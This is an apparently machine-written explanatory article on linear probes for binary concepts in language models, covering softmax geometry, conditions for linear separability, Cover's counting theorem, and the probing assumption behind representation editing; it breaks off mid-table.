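# Linear probes for binary concepts in language models: when a probe separates a concept, and how probes are used to edit representations

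## What are a context embedding, a binary concept and a linear probe?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates some property from a vector inside a neural network. It multiplies each coordinate of the vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Researchers who study language models often fit probes to binary concepts, which are properties with two values, such as male or female, English or French, and true or false. They use the probe's output to measure what the vector encodes. Many also move the vector along the direction given by the probe's weights to change the text that the model produces.

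Probes are widely used. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) lists recent work that applies them to sentiment, hallucination, truthfulness, refusal, a model's uncertainty and the accuracy of its answers.

### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It takes the text so far, called the context, and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program generates text by drawing one token according to these probabilities, appending it to the context and repeating the process.

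The last step of the computation has a simple form, and Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, build their theory of probing and editing on it. The model first turns the context into a vector λ, the context embedding. Each output token y has a vector of its own, the unembedding vector γ_y, which the model learned in training and which stays the same whatever the context. The inner product λ·γ_y (multiply matching coordinates and add) is the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

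P(y | λ) = exp(λ·γ_y) / Σ_y' exp(λ·γ_y')

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to one. In Gemma-3-4B, the language model used in the experiments, the vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens and the vectors have roughly 2,000 coordinates.

A toy model with two coordinates and three tokens illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose the context is "He is my" and its embedding is λ = (1, −1).

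| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| father | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.84 |
| mother | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.11 |
| friend | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.04 |

The embedding λ comes from the last of many layers. A researcher can fit a probe to vectors from earlier layers in the same way, but further layers transform those vectors before the softmax, so the formula above does not tie them to the token probabilities. The formulas for the last layer can therefore motivate work on inner layers, but they do not justify it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the main theoretical results cover only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Agarwal, Navani and Barez, whose study they review, found probing and editing most effective at layer 15 of a 28-layer model.

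### Concepts and where their labels come from

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) define a concept as any factor of variation that can change in isolation. For example, one can translate a French word into English without changing its meaning, or change "king" to "queen" without changing the language. A binary concept W has a base value, W=0, and a target value, W=1. In the notation male⇒female, male is the base value and female is the target. This order determines the sign of any vector that represents the concept. The definition doesn't imply that the model itself has such a category. In his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) describes concepts merely as things that people can articulate.

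What pins a concept down in practice is a list of counterfactual pairs: two outputs that differ only in the concept, such as "father" and "mother" or "king" and "queen". Tokens outside the list, such as "friend", are neutral. The probability of the concept is then the target tokens' share of the probability on all the pairs:

P(W=1 | λ) = (total probability of target tokens) / (total probability of base and target tokens)

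In the toy model this share is 0.114 / (0.844 + 0.114), or 0.12. The calculation leaves out the neutral token, so the share has a value even where the concept hardly matters. If the next token is almost certainly a comma, P(W=1 | λ) is calculated from the tiny probabilities left for the paired words.

The lists are approximate because some rare tokens are missing and some words do not pair off neatly. For example, "buy" and "purchase" both map to the French "acheter". For their verb concepts, such as verb⇒past, Park and colleagues (2026) collected tokens that the model generates after contexts like "I don't want to". They then had the language model Claude identify the base forms and write the pairs, over 300 in all. To find contexts that express each value, they ran 10,000 passages of web text through the model. They assigned a context to the base or the target group if the model's three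 most likely next tokens all belonged to that group and had a combined probability of at least 0.7.

The labels for a binary concept commonly come from either the model's own output or people who label the input text. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for example, each sentence has a label of 0 or 1 for grammaticality, and the probe receives the vector at the sentence's last token, usually a punctuation mark. Some experiments use both sources. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) fits probes on a dataset that separates tokens to which the model assigns high probability from those to which it assigns low probability, then tests them on factually true or false statements.

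The two kinds of label are easy to confuse because they can share a name. A reader would label the context "The queen danced with her" female. But the next word is more likely to be "husband" than "wife", so the output share P(W=1 | λ) for male⇒female should be low. A probe for the subject of the text and a probe for the next word should therefore give opposite outputs on the same embedding, and both could be correct.

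Even when the labels come from a single source, a probe's accuracy can depend on how the concept is worded. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy for "black stone or white stone", but 99% for "my stone or your stone", meaning the stones of the player to move or of the opponent. Below, W refers to the output share unless another kind of label is specified.

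### The probe, its log-odds and its hyperplanes

A linear probe for W consists of a weight vector β_W, with one weight for each coordinate of λ, and an offset b_W. It estimates the probability of the concept as

P(W=1 | λ) = σ(β_W·λ + b_W), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of 4 becomes 0.98. The score is the estimated log-odds of the concept, which is the logarithm of P(W=1)/P(W=0). Log-odds are convenient to model with a weighted sum because both can take any real value.

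A probe with β = (3, 4) and b = −1 gives the embedding λ = (1, −1) from the toy model a score of 3·1 + 4·(−1) − 1 = −2. Since σ(−2) ≈ 0.12, the probe assigns a 12% probability to the female value.

Many other embeddings receive the same score. Moving λ by (4, −3), which is perpendicular to β, gives (5, −4), whose score is also 15 − 16 − 1 = −2. All embeddings with the same score form a probe hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and in a real model a flat set with one dimension fewer than the embedding space. The hyperplanes for different scores are parallel, and β is perpendicular to all of them. The hyperplane with score 0 is the decision boundary, where the probe assigns equal probability to both values. An embedding's distance from this boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the length of β, so (1, −1) is 2/5 = 0.4 units away.

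The probabilities depend on the scale of β and b as well as on the boundary. Multiplying both by ten leaves the boundary unchanged, so every embedding stays on the same side. But the score at (1, −1) goes from −2 to −20, and the probability falls from 12% to about two in a billion. A probe can therefore classify every example correctly and still give very inaccurate probabilities for the concept.

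### Measuring the difference between two outputs

Anyone who edits an embedding needs to know how much the model's output has changed, and straight-line distance between embeddings is a poor guide to this. For example, doubling every unembedding vector and halving every context embedding halves the distances between embeddings but leaves all the logits, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged. In the 2023 paper, Park and colleagues show that the probabilities also stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of the unembeddings, provided that a matching transformation of the embeddings compensates for it. Training depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it cannot single out one version as correct.

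The usual alternative compares the output distributions themselves. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y)).

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. If P is a fair coin, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and Q is a biased coin, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, then using natural logarithms, KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1), which is about 0.51. KL(Q ‖ P) is about 0.37.

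The gap between KL(P ‖ Q) and KL(Q ‖ P) widens as Q becomes more extreme. If Q has probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, KL(P ‖ Q) rises to 2.76, because Q nearly rules out an outcome that has probability 0.5 under P, while KL(Q ‖ P) is only 0.69. For an edit, P is typically the output before the change and Q the output after it, so KL(P ‖ Q) heavily penalises suppressing previously likely tokens.

### Where probes and the linear hypothesis came from

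Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015 work by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings that assign each word a single vector regardless of context. The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio worked on image recognition and fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers of a network, without letting the classifiers influence the network.

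In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the sixteenth. Processing cannot add information about the picture that was not in the input, so Alain and Bengio attribute the drop to later layers arranging the information in a form that a linear classifier can use. A linear probe therefore measures how well a weighted sum can recover a property. If the probe fails, the layer may still contain the information in some other form.

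Linear probing fits with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in a vector space. In 2023, Park and colleagues distinguished three senses of this hypothesis. In the subspace sense, the differences between counterfactual pairs all point the same way, so the difference from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the difference from "man" to "woman". In the measurement sense, a linear probe gives the probability of the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector to an embedding changes the concept without changing other concepts.

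The three senses are not equivalent by definition. In the softmax layer, the denominators cancel within a pair, so the log-odds of "mother" against "father" equal λ·(γ_mother − γ_father), which is linear in λ. If every pair differs in the same direction, that direction predicts the log-odds within each pair, up to a positive factor that may vary from pair to pair. Park and colleagues prove this and show that all three senses coincide under a suitable inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. In their tests on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the word pairs for 26 of 27 concepts, all except thing⇒part, lined up with a common direction clearly better than random word pairs did.

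That is good evidence for the concepts they tested, most of which are grammatical or lexical, but not for everything a model represents. For example, Lee and colleagues cite studies in which representations of the days of the week form a circle. They also note that the 2023 theory gets its direction from word pairs, whereas an ordinary probe learns its direction from labelled examples. The theory does not cover directions learned this way, and the two directions may differ.

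### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe can give the right probability for a concept at one embedding and the wrong probability at another. In the toy model, the probe with β = (3, 4) gives 0.12 at λ = (1, −1), which matches the true share of "mother" only by coincidence. At λ = (1, 0), the probe gives 0.88, but the true share is 0.27. Park and colleagues' 2026 theorem assumes a probe that is right at every embedding, which is a much stronger condition than accuracy on a set of examples.

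A probe that reads a concept perfectly may still give a poor vector for changing it. With only one pair, the toy model has an exact probe, β = (−1, 1) with offset 0. Adding twice this vector to λ moves it to (−1, 1) and raises the share of "mother" from 0.12 to 0.88, but it also raises the probability of "friend" from 0.04 to 0.71. Adding (0, 4) instead moves λ to (1, 3), which is on the same probe hyperplane, so the probe gives the same share of 0.88, but the probability of "friend" drops below 0.01. At inner layers, the model may also make no use of the information that the probe has found, a concern Belinkov raises about probing in general.

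## When can a hyperplane separate the two values of a concept?

A probe separates a concept in the weak sense if it predicts the concept slightly better than a guess that ignores the embedding, and in the strong sense if its hyperplane has every example with W=1 on one side and every example with W=0 on the other. A probe can also give the right probability at each embedding without classifying every example correctly. The data must meet a different condition for each of these three results.

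### Beating a constant guess

A constant guess gives every example the same probability. If 30% of the examples have W=1, the best constant guess is 0.3. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that a linear probe can beat the best constant guess if and only if μ₁, the mean embedding of the examples with W=1, differs from μ₀, the mean embedding of those with W=0.

"Beats" here means having a lower average loss, where the loss is a penalty for inaccurate predictions. Logistic probes normally use the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave the true value. A probability of 0.9 for the true value gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The cross-entropy is a convex function of the probe's score, meaning that its graph curves upwards.

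The proof for equal means uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Replacing every score in a class with the class average therefore never increases the loss. For example, if two examples with W=1 have scores of −1 and 3, their losses are 1.31 and 0.05, which average 0.68. If both had the average score of 1, each loss would be 0.31. Because the score is a weighted sum, the class averages are β·μ₁ + b and β·μ₀ + b. When the means are equal, these averages are equal too, so the replacement gives every example the same score, which is a constant guess. So for every linear probe, some constant guess does at least as well. The argument works for any convex loss.

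For the other direction, start at the best constant guess, where β = 0 and σ(b) equals p, the share of examples with W=1. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the score is σ(score) − W. The gradient of the average loss with respect to β is then

E[(p − W)·λ] = p·E[λ] − p·μ₁ = −p(1 − p)·(μ₁ − μ₀).

If the means differ, this gradient is not zero, and moving β slightly in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss. This half of the proof relies on properties specific to the cross-entropy, so it does not carry over to every convex loss. Belrose and colleagues use the theorem to erase concepts. Their method makes the means equal, so no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction.

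The theorem is about loss and not accuracy. The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or"), with one example at each of the four points (±1, ±1). Let W=0 where the two coordinates are equal and W=1 where they differ. Both class means are (0, 0), so no linear probe can get its average cross-entropy below log 2, or 0.69, the loss from guessing 0.5 every time. But the score 1 − λ₁ − λ₂ has the correct sign at three of the four points:

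| Embedding | W | Score | Classification | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | correct | 0.31 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 | correct | 0.31 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −1 | correct | 0.31 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 3 | wrong | 3.05 |

This probe is 75% accurate, against 50% for a constant guess, yet its average loss is 1.00. It assigns a high probability to the wrong label for the fourth point, and the extra loss on that point is larger than the reduction in loss on the others.

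XOR may explain the Othello experiment, in which linear probes did badly on "black stone or white stone" but well on "my stone or your stone". A stone is black if it belongs to the player to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. Colour is therefore an XOR of ownership and whose turn it is, so a linear probe could do badly on it if the model represents those two along separate directions.

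A representation can also contain an XOR component alongside an ordinary linear one. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study this with two binary concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They measure the direction from circle to square once among red objects and once among blue ones. An XOR component makes these two directions differ because its sign reverses between the colours. If it is perpendicular to the shape component and half as long, the cosine of the angle between the directions is (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6.

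Yang and colleagues derive an approximate error rate for a shape probe trained only on red objects and tested on blue ones, with the scores centred on the blue objects. The rate is Φ(−r·α), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α is the cosine between the two directions and r is half the distance between the blue class means, measured in standard deviations of the scores. With r = 2, the error is 2% when the directions coincide, 12% when α = 0.6 and 50% when they are perpendicular. The formula closely matched the errors in a network trained on synthetic data. In an image network trained on pictures of coloured 3D shapes, the cosine levelled off well below 1.

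### Separating every example in a sample

In a finite sample the two class means almost never coincide, even when the labels are random, so some probe will beat a constant guess on that sample. In a space with thousands of dimensions, separating the sample perfectly is often little harder.

A hyperplane can perfectly separate the two classes in a sample if and only if their convex hulls have no point in common. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to one. In a plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

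Suppose first that a separating hyperplane exists. Every example with W=1 then has a positive score, so every weighted average of these examples does too. Similarly, every weighted average of the examples with W=0 has a negative score. No point can have both a positive and a negative score, so the convex hulls of the two groups do not meet.

Now suppose the hulls do not meet. Let u in the hull of the W=1 examples and v in the hull of the W=0 examples be as close together as possible. The hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects the segment from u to v separates the classes. If a point x in u's hull lay on or beyond this hyperplane, a short step from u towards x would stay in the hull and come closer to v, contradicting the choice of u and v. The same argument applies to v's hull. *Introduction to Discrete Geometry* (Matoušek, 2003) covers the general theorem on separating disjoint convex sets.

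In the XOR example, the convex hulls of the two classes are the diagonals of a square, which cross at the centre, so no line classifies all four points correctly. Each class mean is a weighted average of that class's points, so it lies in the class's hull. A perfectly separable sample therefore has different class means, but classes with different means can still overlap and not be separable.

### How many labellings can a hyperplane separate?

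Given N points, there are 2^N ways to label each one 0 or 1. Thomas Cover's function counting theorem of 1965 gives the number of these labellings that a hyperplane can separate. For a probe with n adjustable numbers, it is

C(N, n) = 2 · [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose n−1) ].

A probe on d-dimensional embeddings has d weights and an offset, so n = d + 1. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, here meaning that no d + 1 of them lie on a common hyperplane. The result also appears in a technical report, Cover (1964), *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*. In *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometry to Steiner and Schläfli in the nineteenth century.

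Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding one point at a time. If a hyperplane that separates a labelling of the first N points can also pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so it can take either label. Otherwise, only one label works. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point leaves n−1 of its n adjustable numbers free, so both labels work for exactly C(N, n−1) of the separable labellings. Hence C(N+1, n) = C(N, n) + C(N, n−1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula.

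For four points in a plane, n = 3 and the formula gives 2·(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. For the points (±1, ±1), the other two are XOR and XOR with 0 and 1 swapped.

In 2,000 dimensions, roughly the size of Gemma-3-4B's context embeddings, the numbers are very different:

| Number of examples | Labellings that a hyperplane can separate |
|---|---|
| up to 2,001 | all |
| 2,002 | all but two |
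| 3,800 | 99.9% |
| 4,002 | 50% |
| 4,200 | 0.1% |

The share of possible labelings that a hyperplane can separate drops from nearly all to nearly none when the number of points passes about twice the number of weights. Cover therefore describes the capacity of a linear classifier as two patterns per weight.

If 500 embeddings of this size are in general position, a hyperplane can separate them under any labels, including random ones. A researcher therefore learns nothing about the concept from a probe that classifies all 500 correctly. This is why researchers use control tasks to check probes. Real embeddings may lie in a smaller subspace, which reduces the number of points the guarantee covers. In a 500-dimensional subspace, for example, it covers only 501. But a small training set can still be easy to separate for reasons unrelated to the concept, so researchers need to test the probe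 on examples outside the training set.

Many hyperplanes can separate the same training set, and Cover calls a new point ambiguous if one of them puts it with W=1 and another puts it with W=0. He calculates how often this happens when every separable labelling is equally likely. In high dimensions, almost every new point is ambiguous until the number of examples passes about twice the dimension. With 20,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, about one new point in nine is still ambiguous.

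These figures are pessimistic for a real concept because, as Cover notes, his calculation leaves out two things that help in practice. Examples of the same category tend to cluster, and training methods tend to put the hyperplane in the middle of the gap between the classes. Good performance on new examples is evidence that the embeddings have some structure of this kind.

### When are the log-odds exactly linear?

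A probe can give exactly the right probabilities even though the classes overlap. Suppose that embeddings with W=1 follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ₁ and covariance matrix Σ, and that embeddings with W=0 follow one with mean μ₀ and the same Σ. The covariance matrix records how widely each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. By Bayes' rule,

log-odds = log(p/(1 − p)) + log f₁(λ) − log f₀(λ),

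where f₁ and f₀ are the densities of the two classes. Apart from a constant that is the same for both, the logarithm of a Gaussian density is −½(λ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(λ − μ). Multiplying this out gives a quadratic term −½λᵀΣ⁻¹λ, a linear term μᵀΣ⁻¹λ and a constant. The quadratic term does not depend on the mean, so it cancels in the subtraction. What remains is β·λ + b, with

β = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) and b = log(p/(1 − p)) − ½(μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀).

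This is the formula for a logistic probe. The weight vector β is the difference in means multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. If the means differ by (2, 2) and the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 4, then β = (2, 0.5), so the noisier coordinate gets less weight.

If two equally common classes are normally distributed in one dimension, with means of 1 and −1 and a variance of 1, the log-odds at a point λ are exactly 2λ, so the probe with β = 2 and b = 0 gives the correct probability at every point. It still puts 16% of the examples on the wrong side because the two distributions overlap, and no classifier could do better.

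If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms no longer cancel. The log-odds then contain

½ λᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)λ,

and no linear probe can match them everywhere. Take one dimension again, with both means at 0, a variance of 4 for W=1 and a variance of 1 for W=0. For equally common classes, the log-odds are (3/8)λ² − 0.69. The probability of W=1 is 0.33 at λ = 0 and 0.94 at both λ = 3 and λ = −3. The embedding contains useful information about the concept, but the means are equal, so no linear probe has a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess.

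Gaussian classes with equal covariances have linear log-odds, but so do many other pairs of classes. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds are linear exactly when the density ratio f₁(λ)/f₀(λ) is the exponential of a weighted sum of the coordinates of λ plus a constant. Multiplying almost any density f₀ by exp(β·λ) and rescaling gives a suitable f₁, so the two classes can have complicated shapes.

### Reading one feature among many

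An embedding represents many concepts at once, and a probe for one concept must not respond to the others. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, distinguish two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the embedding is the sum, over all features i, of the feature's value zᵢ times a fixed vector aᵢ. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with the embedding approximately equals zᵢ.

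Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose that a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (1, 1). Using a_cat itself as the probe gives the wrong answer for a happy text without a cat. The vector b_cat = (1, −1) works because it is perpendicular to a_happy:

| Text | Embedding | Reading with a_cat | Reading with b_cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
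| cat only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| happy only | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| cat and happy | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The best vector for reading a feature can therefore point in a different direction from the vector that represents it. Here the angle between them is 45°. Garg and colleagues prove that the two vectors can be almost perpendicular if their lengths are not restricted.

With more features than dimensions, a probe generally cannot be perpendicular to the representation vectors of all the other features, so some interference remains. This interference stays small if only a few features are active in any one text. If at most k of the m features are active, with values between −1 and 1, and each changes another feature's reading by less than ε/k, the total error in that reading is less than ε. For a fixed ε, vectors with random coordinates of ±1/√d meet this bound once the dimension d is on the order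 of k² log m.

For binary features, an error below ½ is small enough for a threshold to tell 0 from 1. With a million features, ten of them active, and ε = ½, the proof gives about 22,000 dimensions. Squaring the number of features, to a trillion, only doubles this figure, but allowing twenty active features instead of ten quadruples it. These dimensions are sufficient for the random construction, and a better arrangement might need fewer.

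Garg and colleagues also prove that linear probes need a dimension d of at least order (k²/log k)·log(m/k). The table of all readings, with one row for each probe and one column for each representation vector, is a matrix of rank at most d. A low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have many sizeable entries elsewhere. If d is too small, interference from k features adds up in the same direction on some probe, enough to make its reading inaccurate. Non-linear decoding can recover the same features in a dimension of only order k·log(m/k), so a model could linearly represent features that linear probes cannot read.

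The lower bound has the same order when the features are binary and each probe only has to put them on the correct side of a threshold. Adding an offset and an increasing function such as σ does not change the bound, so it also covers logistic probes. But the bound is for reading all m features in every permitted combination, so a single concept may be easy to read in a much smaller space.

If a researcher fits the cat probe only to texts that are not happy, the examples are (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the natural boundary is halfway between them, with weights (1, 0). This probe then detects a cat in every happy text. This would not happen if a_happy were perpendicular to a_cat. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a general version for binary concepts. For linear classifiers trained on a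 limited set of concept combinations to work on all the others, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set they learn from, the embedding must be a sum of separate parts whose directions are perpendicular. They found this structure only partially in the image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, and models with more of it did better on new combinations.

### Concepts that resist linear probes

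Lee and colleagues list several layouts found inside models that would prevent a linear probe from separating the values of certain concepts. Csordás and colleagues found that GRUs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, represent token position concentrically. If the two values of a concept formed evenly filled rings around the same centre, their means would be equal, and no linear probe could beat a constant guess. Other studies found spirals for the numbers in two-digit additions and for the periodic table.

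Some models represent the days of the week in order around a circle. A straight line cuts a circle into two unbroken arcs, so it can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. This limit applies only within the plane of the circle. Seven points in general position in 2,000 dimensions are separable under every labelling, so a probe that uses other coordinates might still succeed on the training examples.

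According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo-7B for relations whose two members often appear together in text, such as a country and its capital. They found none for pairs that rarely appear together, such as a company and its chief executive. This suggests that the same kind of relation can be linear or not depending on how often it appears in the training data, so a result for one set of names may not hold for another.

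## What must be true for a probe to give the concept's probability everywhere?

A probe gives the concept's probability everywhere if its estimate is right at every point of the embedding space, including points that no text produces. In their 2026 paper, Park and colleagues assume that some weight vector β_W and offset b_W achieve this:

P(W=1 | λ) = σ(β_W·λ + b_W) for all λ.

Park and colleagues assume that the probe gives P(W=1 | λ) at every representation λ, and they call this the probing assumption. P(W=1 | λ) is the output share, the target tokens' share of the total probability on all the counterfactual pairs. The unembedding vectors determine its value at every λ, so the assumption is a claim about the model and does not depend on which texts a researcher collects. Their theorem on dual steering, a method for changing a concept with little effect on the rest of the output, needs this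 assumption because an edit can move λ to values that no text produces, and the probe must be correct at those values too.

### What the assumption demands

If a probe gives the right probability everywhere, the concept's probability depends only on the probe's score, so it is the same at every point of a hyperplane where the score is constant. Moving within that hyperplane can change the topic, language or tense of the likely next words, for example by making "king" and "queen" probable instead of "father" and "mother", but it must not change the female words' share of the probability. Across hyperplanes, the probability must follow the logistic curve, so adding 1 to the score always multiplies the odds of W=1 by e, or about 2.72.

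The theorem on dual steering requires only that the probability of W be constant on each hyperplane of equal score, but Park and colleagues call even this a "stringent requirement". It means that no other concept may affect the probability of W except through the score.

Separating two groups of examples is a much weaker condition, because it fixes only the sign of the score at the sampled points. Suppose all male contexts in a sample lie near (−3, 0) and all female ones near (3, 0). The vertical line through the origin separates them, but the sample contains no information about the probability at (3, 10). Assuming Gaussian classes with equal covariances does not determine that probability either. This assumption makes the log-odds linear for labels attached to contexts, but the output share at a given λ does not depend on how the contexts are distributed.

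When λ = 0, every logit is 0, so all tokens are equally likely. If the list has as many base tokens as target tokens, the output share at λ = 0 is ½, so a probe that is right everywhere must have an offset of 0. A probe with a large offset may still work well on real contexts, but it cannot satisfy the probing assumption for such a list.

### Within one pair, the log-odds are always linear

The measurement theorem, which Park and colleagues proved in their 2023 paper, explains why anyone would expect a linear formula at all. Suppose that the difference vectors of all counterfactual pairs point in the same direction:

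γ_target − γ_base = α·γ̄_W, with α > 0,

where the length α may vary from pair to pair. Then for any λ, if the next token is one of the two members of a pair,

log [P(target) / P(base)] = α·(λ·γ̄_W).

As before, the softmax denominators cancel within the pair, and replacing the difference vector by α·γ̄_W gives the formula.

The cancellation works for any two tokens, including unrelated ones such as "father" and "carburettor". With a common direction, the same vector γ̄_W works for every pair of words that differ in the concept, but the probabilities can still differ between pairs because α can vary. If α is 1 for "father" and "mother" but 2 for "king" and "queen", then at an embedding with λ·γ̄_W = 1 the female word has 73% of the pair's combined probability in the first case and 88% in the second.

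Park and colleagues tested the theorem on LLaMA-2. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the difference vectors of its word pairs, using between four and 63 pairs per concept and 35 for French⇒Spanish. They then projected the embeddings of 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia onto the French⇒Spanish direction. As the theorem predicts, the French contexts tended towards negative values and the Spanish ones towards positive values. The male⇒female direction did not distinguish the two languages.

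The contexts were not used to estimate the direction, so this is good evidence that a direction found in the output vocabulary also works on context embeddings. But the experiment only compared two groups' projections onto the direction. It did not check whether the projections gave the right probability, so it supports separation but does not test the probing assumption. The word pairs were also noisy. For example, LLaMA-2 also uses the tokens for the French words "bas" and "est" as pieces of English words such as "basalt" and "estuary".

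Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test in *When Language Representations Interact*, using eight Germanic and Romance languages and three newer models (Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B). In Qwen3-4B, directions that involve French or Spanish clearly separated French from Spanish contexts, while the two sets of contexts largely overlapped along the male⇒female and German⇒English directions. The separation was weaker for closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese.

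The direction for Italian⇒Portuguese also partly separated French from Spanish contexts. This may be correct, because the output share for Italian⇒Portuguese has a value in every context, and a Spanish context may well favour Portuguese words over Italian ones. Comparing the projections with the actual shares would show whether it is.

### When all pairs share one difference vector

The measurement theorem covers one pair at a time, whereas the output share pools all of them. For the pooled share to have exactly linear log-odds, it is enough that the difference vectors have the same length as well as the same direction. Suppose that every target vector equals its partner's base vector plus one fixed vector δ. Then for each pair i,

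exp(λ·γ_target,i) = exp(λ·δ) · exp(λ·γ_base,i).

The factor exp(λ·δ) is the same for all pairs, so it remains when the terms are added up. The total probability of the target tokens is therefore exp(λ·δ) times the total probability of the base tokens, and

log [P(W=1 | λ) / P(W=0 | λ)] = λ·δ.

A probe with β_W = δ and b_W = 0 is then right at every λ.

In this case the concept also splits every pair in the same proportion. Park and colleagues call a distribution with this property concept-factorizable. Formally, the probability of each token is

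- P^W(w) · P^Z(i) for the member of pair i with concept value w, and
- P^Z(y) for a neutral token y.

Here P^W gives the probabilities of the two concept values, and P^Z is the off-target distribution, in which each pair counts as a single outcome. Suppose a model gives "father" 0.45, "mother" 0.15, "uncle" 0.15, "aunt" 0.05 and "friend" 0.20. The female word has 25% of the probability in both pairs, so the distribution is concept-factorizable. Its off-target distribution is 0.60 for a parent, 0.20 for a parent's sibling and 0.20 for "friend". Swapping the probabilities of "uncle" and "aunt" doesn't change the off-target distribution, but the female word then has 25% of the probability in one pair and 75% in the other, so no single P^W fits both.

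An output distribution can be concept-factorizable at one λ by coincidence. It is factorizable at every λ only if all pairs have the same log-odds λ·δ_i at every λ, which requires their difference vectors δ_i to be equal. In practice, the theorem on dual steering also requires equal difference vectors, although it assumes factorizability only at the starting point and on the hyperplane β_W·λ = c where the edit ends. If c is not 0, the points on this hyperplane span the whole space. The difference δ_i − δ_j must be perpendicular to all of them, so it must be zero. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the factorizability condition may not always hold.

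A shared difference vector is also very nearly necessary for the probing assumption itself. If a probe is right everywhere, then

Σ_i exp(λ·γ_target,i) = exp(b_W) · Σ_i exp(λ·(γ_base,i + β_W)) for all λ.

Both sides are sums of exponentials, and two such sums agree everywhere only if they contain the same terms. If there are as many target tokens as base tokens, b_W is 0 and the target vectors must be exactly the base vectors shifted by β_W, but the list can pair them in any way. For example, suppose base tokens at (0, 0) and (0, 1) have partners at (1, 1) and (1, 0), respectively. The probe β = (1, 0) gives the correct overall share at every λ, but probability splits differently within the two pairs wherever λ₂ is not 0.

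These sums are also smooth enough that a probe that gives the concept's exact probability throughout even one small ball must give it everywhere. A probe that is wrong anywhere is therefore at best a good approximation in the region where real embeddings lie.

### When the pairs differ

A small change to the difference vectors is enough to break the probing assumption. Let the embedding space have two coordinates, and let the base tokens be "father" at (0, 1) and "king" at (0, −1). The second coordinate of λ then controls whether the text is about families or royalty. The table gives the female share P(W=1 | λ) for three choices of the difference vectors, with the one for "father" and "mother" first:

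| Embedding λ | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (1, 0) and (2, 0) | (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| (1, −5) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
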